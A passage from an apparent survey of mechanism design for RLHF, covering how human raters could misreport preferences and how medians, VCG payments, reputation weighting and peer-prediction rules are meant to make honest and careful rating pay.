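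How a developer collects comparisons can change the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports later work finding that if a single rater judges each pair, RLHF agrees with the majority and ranks an answer first if it beats every other answer head to head. A rule like this would not let the lone supporter of B succeed in the example. But it is not a dictatorship and has more than two possible winners, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem there must be other situations in which someone can gain by lying.

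### How one rater can spoil the result

A developer could instead estimate each rater's preferences separately and then look for the behaviour that is best for the group. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show that this can make lying even more powerful. In their model, every answer has known features, such as clarity and humour, and each rater gives every feature a weight. An answer's value to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. Each rater judges a fixed list of pairs of answers. Honest raters choose with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their true weights, while strategic raters choose as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise social welfare, the average value to the raters.

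A simple example has two raters. The first cares only about clarity and the second only about humour, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores ½ for clarity and ½ for humour, and answer B scores ¾ for clarity and 0 for humour. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the developer chooses A. But the first rater can pretend that she dislikes humour as much as she likes clarity. A's apparent total then falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the developer chooses B. She gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second rater gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to do as well as possible for the worst-off rater.

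The damage can be much greater if a rater exaggerates a feature that nobody cares about. In an example adapted from the paper's proof, ten raters care only about clarity, an eleventh cares only about mentions of her home town, and nobody cares about bullet points. Each rater has a weight of 1 for what they like, and the highest weight the developer allows is 10.

| | Clarity | Home town | Bullet points | True total value | Apparent total after the lie |
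|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |

The eleventh rater pretends to care only about bullet points and gives them a weight of 10. The developer chooses B, so she gains 0.01 and the others lose 9.9 in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by misreporting, even when the developer has unlimited data.

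The eleventh rater can claim such a large weight by picking the answer with more bullet points every time. If two answers differ by one unit of a feature, a rater with a weight of 1 picks the one with more of it 73 percent of the time, and a rater with a weight of 10 almost always does. The honest raters sometimes pick the answer with fewer bullet points, so they seem to care less.

Combining all the comparisons would limit her influence, because her choices would make up only one-eleventh of the data. If each pair differed by one unit of a single feature, the combined data would give clarity a weight of about 0.9 and bullet points about 0.2, and A would still win. A developer who keeps the raters separate, perhaps to be fairer to people with unusual tastes, loses this protection.

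### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a developer who insists on a strategyproof method may pay heavily for it. Suppose each rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to her. With k raters, any strategyproof method has a worst case in which

best possible welfare − welfare achieved ≥ (k − 1)/k

welfare achieved / best possible welfare ≤ 1/k

With two raters, the method may lose close to half of the possible welfare, and with ten, close to 90 percent. The examples in the proof can come as close to these limits as you like. More data doesn't help, because the problem is how the method uses people's preferences, even when it knows them perfectly.

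The proof treats RLHF as an election with the possible answers as candidates. Each rater's favourite is worth 1 to her, her second choice is worth almost 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing. Any strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either let one rater decide or limit the winners to two answers.

When one of ten raters decides, she might choose an answer that is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else. Average welfare is then 0.1, but it could have been almost 1 if her second choice was everyone else's favourite. Limiting the winners to two answers can be even worse, because all the raters might want something else.

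Drawing a dictator by lot can still miss a good compromise. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, which is worth almost nothing to the others, but they all have the same second choice. That second choice would be an excellent compromise, but a random dictator never picks it.

A worst case is the most unfavourable set of preferences that raters could have. The theorem proves that such a set exists for every strategyproof method, but it does not show that a developer is likely to meet it. If all the raters agree, making any one of them dictator gives the best possible result. If eight out of ten want one answer and two want another, and each answer is worth 1 to the people who want it and 0 to the others, a random dictator achieves an average welfare of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 85 percent of the best possible 0.8. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*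 points out that worst-case analysis can rule out methods that would work well on realistic data.

A method that isn't strategyproof does badly in the bullet-point example only because somebody lies skilfully, but a strategyproof method can lose most of the possible welfare even when everyone is honest. A developer who expects very few raters to lie might therefore reasonably prefer a method that raters could manipulate. Some methods compromise by allowing a small gain from lying, such as the median-based method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose and the one in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025).

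### Do real raters know or care enough to manipulate?

Cho knew how the assistant would combine the reports and what her colleagues wanted. A paid rater usually knows much less about how the developer will train the model or what the other raters think, and she may never use the finished product. She also has little influence. If the burying example had 500 raters instead of five, in the same proportions, 51 of them would have to bury A to change the winner.

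There is also little direct evidence that raters do this. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote their own views, but give no recorded case. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from voting theory, and a computer program produced the misleading path in the grid.

Exaggerating takes less knowledge than these examples suggest. Suppose 100 people share the assistant, the other 99 ask for 5 on average, and one person wants 5.5. She would have to ask for 55 to get exactly that, so her best option is to ask for 10, the maximum. She only needs to know that the average will probably be too low for her. Her exaggeration raises the setting by less than 0.05 compared with an honest report. As the group grows, the gain from lying shrinks, but the best lie becomes more extreme, even for people who nearly agree with everyone else.

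People may still have reason to misreport their preferences when they don't know how others will vote. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) shows that impossibility results hold even for voters who think of the other votes only as independent draws from the same distribution.

Some people also care what an AI learns even when they have nothing to gain from it. In the experiments by Treiman and colleagues, participants gave up small amounts of money to train an AI that only strangers would encounter, and they didn't need to know how the training worked to do this. Raters with strong views about politics or religion might be just as willing to slant their answers, and they would lose nothing by it unless the developer checked their work.

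People have less reason to misreport their preferences when they lose something by doing so. Fickinger and colleagues study a robot that several people take turns to operate before it acts for the whole group. Suppose one person's favourite action is worth 0.5 to her each time and no other action is worth more than 0.3. If she has three turns and the robot then acts once, she gives up at least 0.6 by choosing other actions on every turn. The robot's single action can't make up for that, so she does better to be honest. They also compare this with ordinary voting in a case with three people and three options, where each person acts once and the robot acts once. Having to demonstrate a choice instead of just announcing it prevents manipulation for one-ninth of all possible sets of preferences.

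Chatbot training is at the other extreme. A rater loses nothing by clicking on the worse answer, and the finished model may answer millions of questions. This is the small-α case, where the impossibility results apply. The objection about knowledge and motivation is therefore most convincing for large groups of paid raters who judge everyday questions. It is less convincing when a few people judge a controversial subject or when users' own ratings shape a model they will keep using.

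## Can the learning rule make honest reports the best choice?

Ann, Ben and Cho's assistant could combine their numbers by taking the middle report (the median) instead of the average. Honest reports of 4, 4 and 7 would then give a setting of 4. Cho would like longer answers, but the median stays at 4 whether she asks for 7, 10 or 0. Ann and Ben already have what they want, so all three can safely be honest.

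Under the median, no one would gain by misreporting if Ben wanted 5 either. Honest reports would then give a setting of 5. Cho wants longer answers, but she could change the setting only by asking for less than 5, which would shorten them. Ann, who wants shorter answers, could change it only by asking for more than 5, which would lengthen them. If a false report changes the median, it moves it further from what that person wants.

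This argument assumes that each person has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Kleine Buening and colleagues credit the result about medians to a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin. The result can fail when someone's preferences have two peaks. Suppose Ann wants 2, Ben wants 6 and Cho wants 9, but Cho prefers 2 to 6 because she can read a 2 at a glance, while a 6 is too long to skim and too short to be useful. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 6, but Cho can change it to 2 by reporting 2. Fickinger and colleagues think that people's goals in real tasks can easily have several peaks. For example, a driver may be happy to pass an obstacle on either side, but not to steer straight at it.

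The median can also leave the group less satisfied overall. Measured by squared distance, the group's total dissatisfaction is 9 at the median setting of 4, compared with 6 at the honest average of 5. But the group can count on that average only if its members report honestly. When Ann, Ben and Cho all misreported to shift the average, it fell to 4. The median also gives them 4, but with it the company learns what each of them wants.

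According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, every strategyproof method works as if it offered each person a menu that depends only on the other people's reports, and then gave her the item she likes best. If Ann asks for 3 and Ben for 6, then under the median, Cho's menu is every setting from 3 to 6, and her honest request for 7 gets her 6, the best item on it. Under the average, if Ann and Ben both ask for 4, Cho's menu runs from 2.7 to 6, but an honest request for 7 gets her only 5, so she has to lie to get 6.

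### A median for reward models

A reward model has many features instead of one scale, and the developer has to work out what each rater wants from noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to this situation in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable. The method has five steps:

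1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given her answers. It is wide for features that her comparisons hardly tested.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each rater and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
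4. For each policy, or way of answering, that the model could adopt, calculate the group's welfare under every plausible median and note the lowest figure.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest figure is highest.

The last two steps make the method pessimistic. If one policy's welfare could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.2 to 1.3, the method chooses the first because its lowest possible welfare is higher.

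In an earlier example, one rater out of eleven spoiled the result by claiming a weight of 10 for bullet points. The other ten care about clarity, so with enough data the median weight is 1 for clarity and 0 for everything else, and the method chooses the clear answer whether or not she lies. Her claim counts as one weight above the median for bullet points, however large it is.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can hurt a minority with a strong need. In the college-admissions example, the chatbot would leave out the Pell Grant information because its median value is −1, even though its average value is 3.2. The method can't act on how strongly the minority feels, because anyone could claim to feel strongly.

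### What the method guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove two main results, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first limits how much rater i can gain by lying:

gain ≤ c × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The second limits how much welfare the group loses compared with the best policy:

loss ≤ c × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ\* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The symbols have these meanings:

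- d is the number of features, k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons that each rater makes.
- κᵢ measures how poorly rater i's comparisons cover the policies that the model could adopt. It is large if some policy depends heavily on features that her comparisons barely tested.
- κ\* is the same measure for the best policy alone, using the rater with the poorest coverage.
- c stands for constants, which may differ from term to term and which the paper does not calculate.

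The first bound has to account for every policy because a liar might push the model towards one that nobody would otherwise choose. She can't make her own coverage worse, since it depends on which pairs she sees, not on her answers.

A rough comparison can ignore the constants, the logarithms and the coverage. With ten features and 1,000 answers from each rater, √(d/n) is 0.1, and the number of raters hardly affects the gain from lying. But the second bound multiplies √(d/n) by k, the number of raters. With 100 raters, the result is 10, and each rater would have to give ten million answers to bring it back down to 0.1.

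This happens because k × √(d/n) equals √(d × k²/n), which shrinks only if n grows faster than k². A company that doubles its raters needs four times as many answers from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the term the same. If it adds raters without asking each one more questions, the first term of the bound falls and the second rises.

These are upper bounds, and the actual loss may be far lower. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that any method can lose about √(d/n) in the worst case, but they do not show that the extra factor of k is unavoidable. That factor stays in their bound even when all the raters have identical tastes. The same bound applies if raters stop being honest and each follows whatever strategy is best for them regardless of what the others do.

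The first term shrinks because the median of many raters' weights approaches their average, which happens only if tastes are spread evenly around the average. In the Pell Grant example, the median stays at −1 and the average at 3.2 however many students take part.

### Do language models fit the assumptions?

The impossibility results for strategyproof methods apply when raters can rank the possible behaviours in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid these results by assuming that the behaviours fill a box, or hyperrectangle, in which every combination of feature levels is available. Their method can then decide separately whether to provide more or less of each feature. With perfect data, it provides as much as possible of every feature that most raters like and as little as possible of every feature that most dislike. This is a majority vote on each feature, and majority voting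 between two alternatives is strategyproof.

A chatbot's features are rarely so independent. No answer can be both the shortest and the most thorough. Suppose an answer can be clear or humorous but not both, and three raters have these weights:

| | Clarity | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Median if all are honest | 4 | 3 |
| Median if Rater 3 claims 0 for clarity | 2 | 3 |

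If everyone is honest, the method picks the clear answer, although Rater 3 would prefer the humorous one. She can get the humorous answer by claiming that clarity is worth nothing to her, but the total value to the three raters then falls from 11 to 9. If an answer could be both clear and humorous, the method would provide both, and she would have no reason to lie.

The weighted sum of features is a simplification too. A joke that suits a birthday message would ruin a letter of condolence, so a single weight for humour can't fit both. *Algorithmic Impact*, which makes the same assumption, points out that a developer can add features for such cases, for example by counting jokes in birthday messages separately. But each new feature increases d. Suppose a language model represents a text with 4,096 numbers, and a developer used those numbers as the features. Each rater would then need to make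 about 410,000 comparisons to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1. There is also no reason to expect a chatbot's possible answers to fill a box in such a space.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat limits on the form of the reward as a source of failure separate from the choice of voting rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards and restricted sets of policies to future work.

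A rater may not have fixed weights. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot, especially about questions of value. A better rule for combining answers can't supply an opinion that a rater doesn't have. In two RLHF datasets, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

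Some researchers skip the assumptions and have a computer search for a rule under which people gain little by lying. The computer tries out lies during training and penalises any rule that rewards them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that the computer may miss the best lie, making the rule look safer than it is. People who search harder, or whose preferences differ from the training examples, may then find lies that benefit them.

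### Voting on every question

*Algorithmic Impact*, published in August 2026, shows how to do without the box while keeping the weighted sums. Its model covers a series of questions with two possible answers each, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person's weights imply an answer to every question, and the method settles each question by a vote, for instance by majority. Nobody can gain by voting for the answer she likes less, or by exaggerating, since a vote doesn't record how strongly she prefers an answer.

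The developer can use a single model instead of storing thousands of verdicts. The paper proves that such a model can give every person the same total welfare as the whole series of votes, exactly or as nearly as the developer likes, although it may decide some individual questions differently. The proof starts from the weights people report and does not cover how to estimate them from noisy comparisons. Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel, so the Pell Grant information would lose the vote again.

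More surprisingly, the paper finds that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof in a special case, where raters answer without random error and each is equally likely to judge any question. The fitted model then has the same expected effect as picking one rater at random and following her wishes. For example, if there is only one question and 70 of 100 raters prefer a brief answer, the model learns to be brief 70 percent of the time. A rater who prefers brevity but votes for detail only lowers this to 69 percent.

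In the earlier example of burying, one rater got her way by ranking a strong rival last. Her lie worked because the developer used only the answer with the highest score. Here the model answers at random in proportion to the votes. In practice, developers train language models to favour high-scoring answers, and Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in behaviour. Weaker training might therefore give raters less reason to lie, but the model would then often give answers that most people don't want, as a lottery over dictators does.

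### Making false signals expensive

Cho loses nothing by typing a false number. Fickinger and colleagues look for situations in which a false signal costs the sender something, so that the robot does not need a special rule for combining signals. Their model of several people training one robot counts both the reward from a person's own work and the reward from what the robot does later. Give the second a weight of 1 and the first a weight of β. If M is the most that the robot's action could be worth to her, and γ is the smallest amount by which her favourite action beats any less valuable one, she does best to be honest whenever

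β > M/γ

She loses more than M by choosing a worse action, and the robot can't make up for that loss. If her favourite action is worth 10 and the next best is worth 9, β has to be above 10. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement collegial when people earn enough of their reward through their own actions for this to work. The result holds however the robot uses the demonstrations, even under rules that would be easy to manipulate in an ordinary vote. In their grid simulation, the strategic person became honest once β passed 100, and social welfare rose considerably.

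Smaller losses from lying can also make honesty the best choice. Imagine that three people are choosing among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a tie is settled by a random draw. The options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to you, and one of the other people has voted for your second choice and the other for your third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to you on average, while a vote for your second choice gets you 0.4. Now suppose that you must first carry out the option you vote for yourself, and that you get its value from doing so. Honesty is then the better choice, because it is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to you, while lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

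In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a person can gain by lying for one-third of all possible preferences if people only announce their votes, but for one-ninth if they have to act on them. That is a reduction of two-ninths, whereas their first paper gave one-ninth. A direct calculation from the example supports the later figures.

The same reasoning applies to the robot that people take turns to operate. Suppose it counts each person's most frequent action over T turns as her vote and carries out the winning action once. To change her vote, a person has to spend about half of her turns on something other than her favourite. With the values used earlier, 0.5 for her favourite and at most 0.3 for anything else, she loses at least 0.2 × T/2 by doing this and can gain at most 0.5, so she should be honest if T is greater than 5.

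The condition gets harder to meet as the robot acts more often. If it acts 100 times after learning from people, a successful lie could be worth 100 times as much, and each person would need more than 500 turns. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight people put on their own demonstrations falls as the robot acts more. The chess fan who skipped comedy made a similar trade when she gave up one clip she would probably have enjoyed to influence the next ten. People have almost no reason to demonstrate honestly if a robot will take over the job completely after a short training period.

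Even honest demonstrations reveal only what each person likes best. Suppose three actions are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The second action has the highest combined value, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would demonstrate it.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that carries out each action only once for each person. After a person has chosen her favourite, she moves on to her second choice, and so on until she has revealed her whole ranking. An action earns one point from each person who chooses it first, half a point from each who chooses it second, a third of a point for third place, and so on. The robot finally picks an action at random, and actions with higher scores are more likely to be picked. In the example, the middle action, which is the compromise, scores 1 and the other two score 1.33 each,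 so the compromise has a 27 percent chance if the robot reaches this stage.

The robot may also stop after any round and pick an action completely at random, which gives people a reason not to save their favourites for later. In the worst case, the best possible welfare is about √(m × log m) times what this robot achieves, where m is the number of actions. With 100 actions, that factor is about 21, apart from an unknown constant. The robot learns how people rank the actions, but not how much they prefer one to another.

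The penalty also has to fall on false signals and not on true ones. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. But those consequences also discourage honest remarks that an employer might dislike, so Tay would have learned what people are willing to say at work.

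### Weighting raters by their record

A company that asks the same raters for feedback every week can give more weight to those who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to do this that makes honesty worthwhile. For each pair of answers, a rater reports a probability q that the first is better. The company trains its model on the weighted average of the reports, releases it, and later finds out from customers which answer was in fact better. It records this as p, which is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. It then updates the rater's weight:

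new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (q − p)²)

The number α controls how severely the company punishes errors. Suppose a rater believes that the first answer has a 70 percent chance of being better. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1 would raise it to 0.3, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. Her expected error is lowest at 0.7, so a rater who wants as much weight as possible over time should report what she believes.

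Small changes to the formula can mean that honesty is no longer the best choice. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a company that awards a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and nothing for a larger one. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports it honestly and 0.6 if she reports 0.8. Even Hedge, a standard method that multiplies the weight by e^(−α × squared error), encourages some exaggeration, although its updates are almost the same as Hao and Duan's when α is small.

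Hao and Duan also compare the company's error with the error it would have made by following the single most accurate rater from the start. With N raters and T rounds, they prove that the average difference per round is at most

3 × √(ln N / (2T))

The difference eventually disappears, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 50 raters and weekly updates, the limit after a year is 0.58, while a company that reported 0.5 for everything would have an error of only 0.25. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take about 7,000 weeks. The method worked much faster in a simulation with five raters, where the most accurate rater had over 90 percent of the weight after 500 rounds.

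This is good if the question has a correct answer but bad if it is a matter of taste, because a rule that gives nearly all the weight to one person is close to a dictatorship, even if she earned the position. The 2024 paper treats customers' experience as the truth, so a rater keeps her weight by predicting what customers will prefer. If she dislikes flattering answers but knows that customers enjoy them, the rule rewards her for predicting flattery without collecting her own opinion. Customers may also be strategic, like the listener who skips songs she enjoys.

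The 2026 paper avoids this difficulty by using questions with factual answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy. Road sensors or transmission records later provide the answers. Hao and Duan prove that the method tolerates occasional mistakes in these checks. If each check has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a rater who is 90 percent sure does best to report 86 percent. But the proof assumes that the mistakes are independent of what raters report, so it does not cover mistakes caused by a shared taste for flattery.

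To test their method in practice, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were in use. They report that their method clearly beat the alternatives. Because the reports came from a dataset of radio measurements, the test shows how well the method finds accurate sources, but not whether people respond to it by being honest.

In both papers, the proof of honesty also depends on raters wanting weight for its own sake or for the money that comes with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters are more likely to care about how the finished model behaves. Such a rater could be accurate for months on questions she didn't care about, then use the weight she had earned to slant the model on the few she did. If she did this in the last week, she would have no future weight to lose.

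The same issue explains an apparent disagreement about medians. Hao and Duan claimed in 2024 that the median is not truthful, because raters who want the company to choose their report will try to guess the middle and could all end up reporting the same arbitrary number. Ann doesn't mind whose report the assistant uses as long as the setting is close to 4, so she can safely report honestly under the median. The 2026 paper accepts that the median can be truthful but argues that it wastes expertise. If two raters report 0.6 and a third, who is always right, reports 1, the median is still 0.6.

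Raters' answers to many questions can't be checked against later facts, so some crowdsourcing systems estimate each worker's reliability from how closely her answers match the others'. Hao and Duan prove that this method does not guarantee that honest reporting is a worker's best choice, since she can get more weight for her answers by reporting what she expects the majority to say rather than what she believes.

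## Can payments make raters truthful and careful?

A company can also use money to influence what people report. The payment's purpose depends on what each rater wants. Cho cares how long the shared assistant's answers are, so she needs a reason not to exaggerate. A contractor who will never use the assistant has little reason to exaggerate, but she may want to earn her fee without reading the answers, so she needs a reason to read them.

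### Charging people for their influence

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cho are choosing between a brief and a detailed version of the assistant. Getting the detailed version is worth $5 a month to Cho. Getting the brief one is worth $3 to Ann and $4 to Ben. If each names an amount and the version with the higher total wins, the brief version wins by $7 to $5 when everyone is honest. But Cho could get the detailed version by claiming it is worth $8 to her.

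The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, removes this temptation by charging each person for what her report costs the others:

- Without Ann, detailed would have won by $5 to $4. Her report costs Cho $5 and gains Ben $4, so she pays $1.
- Without Ben, detailed would have won by $5 to $3, so he pays $2.
- Without Cho, brief would have won anyway, so she pays nothing.

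If Cho claimed $8, she would win but have to pay $7, the amount Ann and Ben would lose, for something worth only $5 to her. Ann can't reduce her charge by understating her wish. Her charge stays at $1 for any claim above $1, and with a claim below $1 she would lose a version worth $3 to her. Honesty is therefore best for everyone, whatever the others report. Zhang and colleagues present the mechanism as the general form of the second-price auction. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers rules that use only rankings.

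Unlike the median, VCG can account for how strongly people feel. Suppose 80 of 100 students would each pay $1 to keep the Pell Grant information out of a chatbot's answers, and the other 20 would each pay $20 to keep it in. The information stays in, because the total for keeping it is $400 and the total for leaving it out is $80. No single student's report changes the result, so nobody pays anything.

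But a student who needs a grant may not have $20. If the 20 students could afford only $3 each, their total would be $60, and the chatbot would leave the information out. Dollar amounts depend on what people can spend as well as what they need, so the charges are hard to defend as a way to decide how a widely used AI should behave.

They are also awkward to run. The company can't simply return the $3 it collects to the three colleagues, because a refund that depended on their reports could make lying profitable again. Ann and Ben could also agree to claim $10 each, and then neither would pay, because brief would win without either one's claim. And raters expect a developer to pay them rather than charge them.

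### Several groups, one model

The charges make more sense for organisations that are already sharing a cost. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine several hospitals in a city that pay a provider to fine-tune one language model for all of them. Each hospital reports its size and a reward model that scores possible answers. The provider then looks for the model with the highest value of

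sum over hospitals of (size × average reward) − penalty for departing from the original model

Without charges, a hospital that sees at least some value in every answer, but likes some more than others, can always gain by claiming to like its least favourite answers less than it does. Sun and colleagues therefore extend VCG to include the penalty term. Each hospital pays

the best total the others could have had without it − the others' total under the chosen model

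where both totals subtract the penalty. They prove that honesty about both size and preferences is then best whatever the others report, and that no honest hospital pays more than the model is worth to it. The provider has little freedom to design fairer charges. Under common versions of the penalty, any other charge that makes honesty best can differ only by an amount that the hospital's own report doesn't affect. The method also needs an objective that is a sum, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which looks after the worst-off rater.

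Reward models are never exact, but small errors create little incentive to lie. If each reward is off by at most ε, a hospital with w staff can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. With 50 staff and errors of up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the hospital can gain at most 1 by lying, while the model could be worth up to 50 to it.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle. To calculate the charges exactly, the provider has to retrain the model without each hospital in turn, so ten hospitals require ten extra training runs, and a thousand individual raters would require a thousand. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer guarantees that honesty is best. The provider can also stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave it owing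 money to a hospital.

One test of the charges used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and two simulated groups, such as one that valued harmless answers and one that valued humour. Each group could gain by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much it differed from the other. With the charges, groups did best by being honest in every case tested. The test covered only these two kinds of lie, and no real organisation took part.

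### Checking the work

The contractor's main temptation is to save effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who judges each pair of answers carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Judging carefully takes effort, and the company can't see η. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort it can't observe.

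One familiar check is to mix in test questions whose answers the company already knows. A rater who clicks at random has a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, while someone who is right nine times in ten has a 99 percent chance. This works well for questions such as which of two answers gives the correct date, but nobody knows which of two good poems a rater ought to prefer. If the company chooses the preferred poem itself, it pays raters for guessing its taste. If it tests them only on pairs where one answer is obviously bad, they can pass by skimming.

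An expert could instead check a sample of a rater's ordinary work, but on close questions this reveals very little about whether the rater was careful. Suppose 60 percent of people would prefer the first of two answers, and the rater and the expert each have a 60 percent chance of preferring it. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. If 95 percent of people would prefer the same answer, the careful rater agrees 90.5 percent of the time.

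Liu and colleagues calculated how many answers an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. For three of the four preference datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 answers to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, even assuming, generously, that the expert knew what share of people preferred each answer. They point out that a company with enough money for this could hire the experts to do the rating. It would then need a way to check the experts.

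They propose repeating some questions and seeing whether the rater gives the same answer twice. The chance that she does is

½ + η × (1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for a careful rater who sometimes changes her mind. If δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats herself 95 percent of the time, someone who is careful four times out of five does so 86 percent of the time, and a coin-tosser 50 percent of the time. The check no longer depends on whether other people share her tastes.

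Checking raters by asking the same question twice depends on careless raters answering at random. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer will pass unless the company swaps the positions of the answers the second time. Swapping won't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, or one who slants every answer about a politician in the same direction.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways the company could use the results to set her pay. It could offer a fixed bonus for passing a certain score, or pay in proportion to the score. They measure both against an ideal contract, in which the company sees η directly. With n checks, the company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Four times as many checks therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half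 with the bonus. Proportional pay does better as the number of checks grows if raters can be slightly more or less careful. Earlier theory favoured the bonus under the assumption that raters choose between a few fixed levels of effort.

### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction scores a rater against other raters' answers instead of a known correct answer. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they match, so if a match pays a dollar, two raters who always click the left-hand answer earn a dollar per comparison. Two careful raters who each independently pick the better answer 80 percent of the time match on only 68 percent of comparisons, so they earn an average of 68 cents.

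Paying raters to agree with each other can reward lying even when everyone else is honest. Suppose raters label answers as harmful or fine, one answer in ten is harmful, and each rater gets 80 percent of labels right. When a rater thinks an answer is harmful, she is right only 31 percent of the time, because most answers are fine and raters mistake some of them for harmful ones. There is a 38 percent chance that her colleague also calls the answer harmful, so she is more likely to get paid if she says "fine".

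*Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) reports that, with two possible labels, paying raters simply for matching each other rewards honesty when whatever a rater sees makes it more likely than not that the others saw the same. Otherwise, she does better by not revealing what she saw. Waggoner and Chen show in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014) that such payments bring out what everybody knows that everybody knows. They add that this is essentially the best any method can do when nobody can verify the answers and there are no restrictions on what people know.

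Many later rules add such restrictions and reward only agreement beyond what chance would produce. One version pays a rater a dollar if her label matches her colleague's label for the same answer, and charges her a dollar if it matches his label for another answer picked at random. The table shows what she can expect when she thinks an answer is harmful.

| She reports | Chance of matching on the same answer | Chance of matching on a different answer | Expected pay |
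|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 38% | 26% | 12 cents |
| Fine | 62% | 74% | −12 cents |

Honesty now pays. If everyone says "fine" every time, the payment and the charge cancel out and they all earn nothing.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts this idea to comparisons, with RLHF as one intended use. Suppose a rater says that answer A is better than B. If she is right, a third answer C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The company can therefore pay her when a second rater prefers C to B and charge her when another prefers C to A. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that each rater then does best by being honest if the others are honest, and that raters earn more when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy.

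Paying raters for plain agreement can be safe when they rank several answers. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay a rater for each pair of items that she and another randomly chosen rater put in the same order. Neither order of two answers is more likely before anyone has read them, whereas "harmful" was a rare label. A rater who thinks A is better therefore has good reason to expect the other rater to agree. Honesty gives her at least as good a chance as lying of reaching any given level of pay, so it also suits someone who dislikes risk. Always clicking the left-hand answer doesn't help if each rater sees the answers in a different random order.

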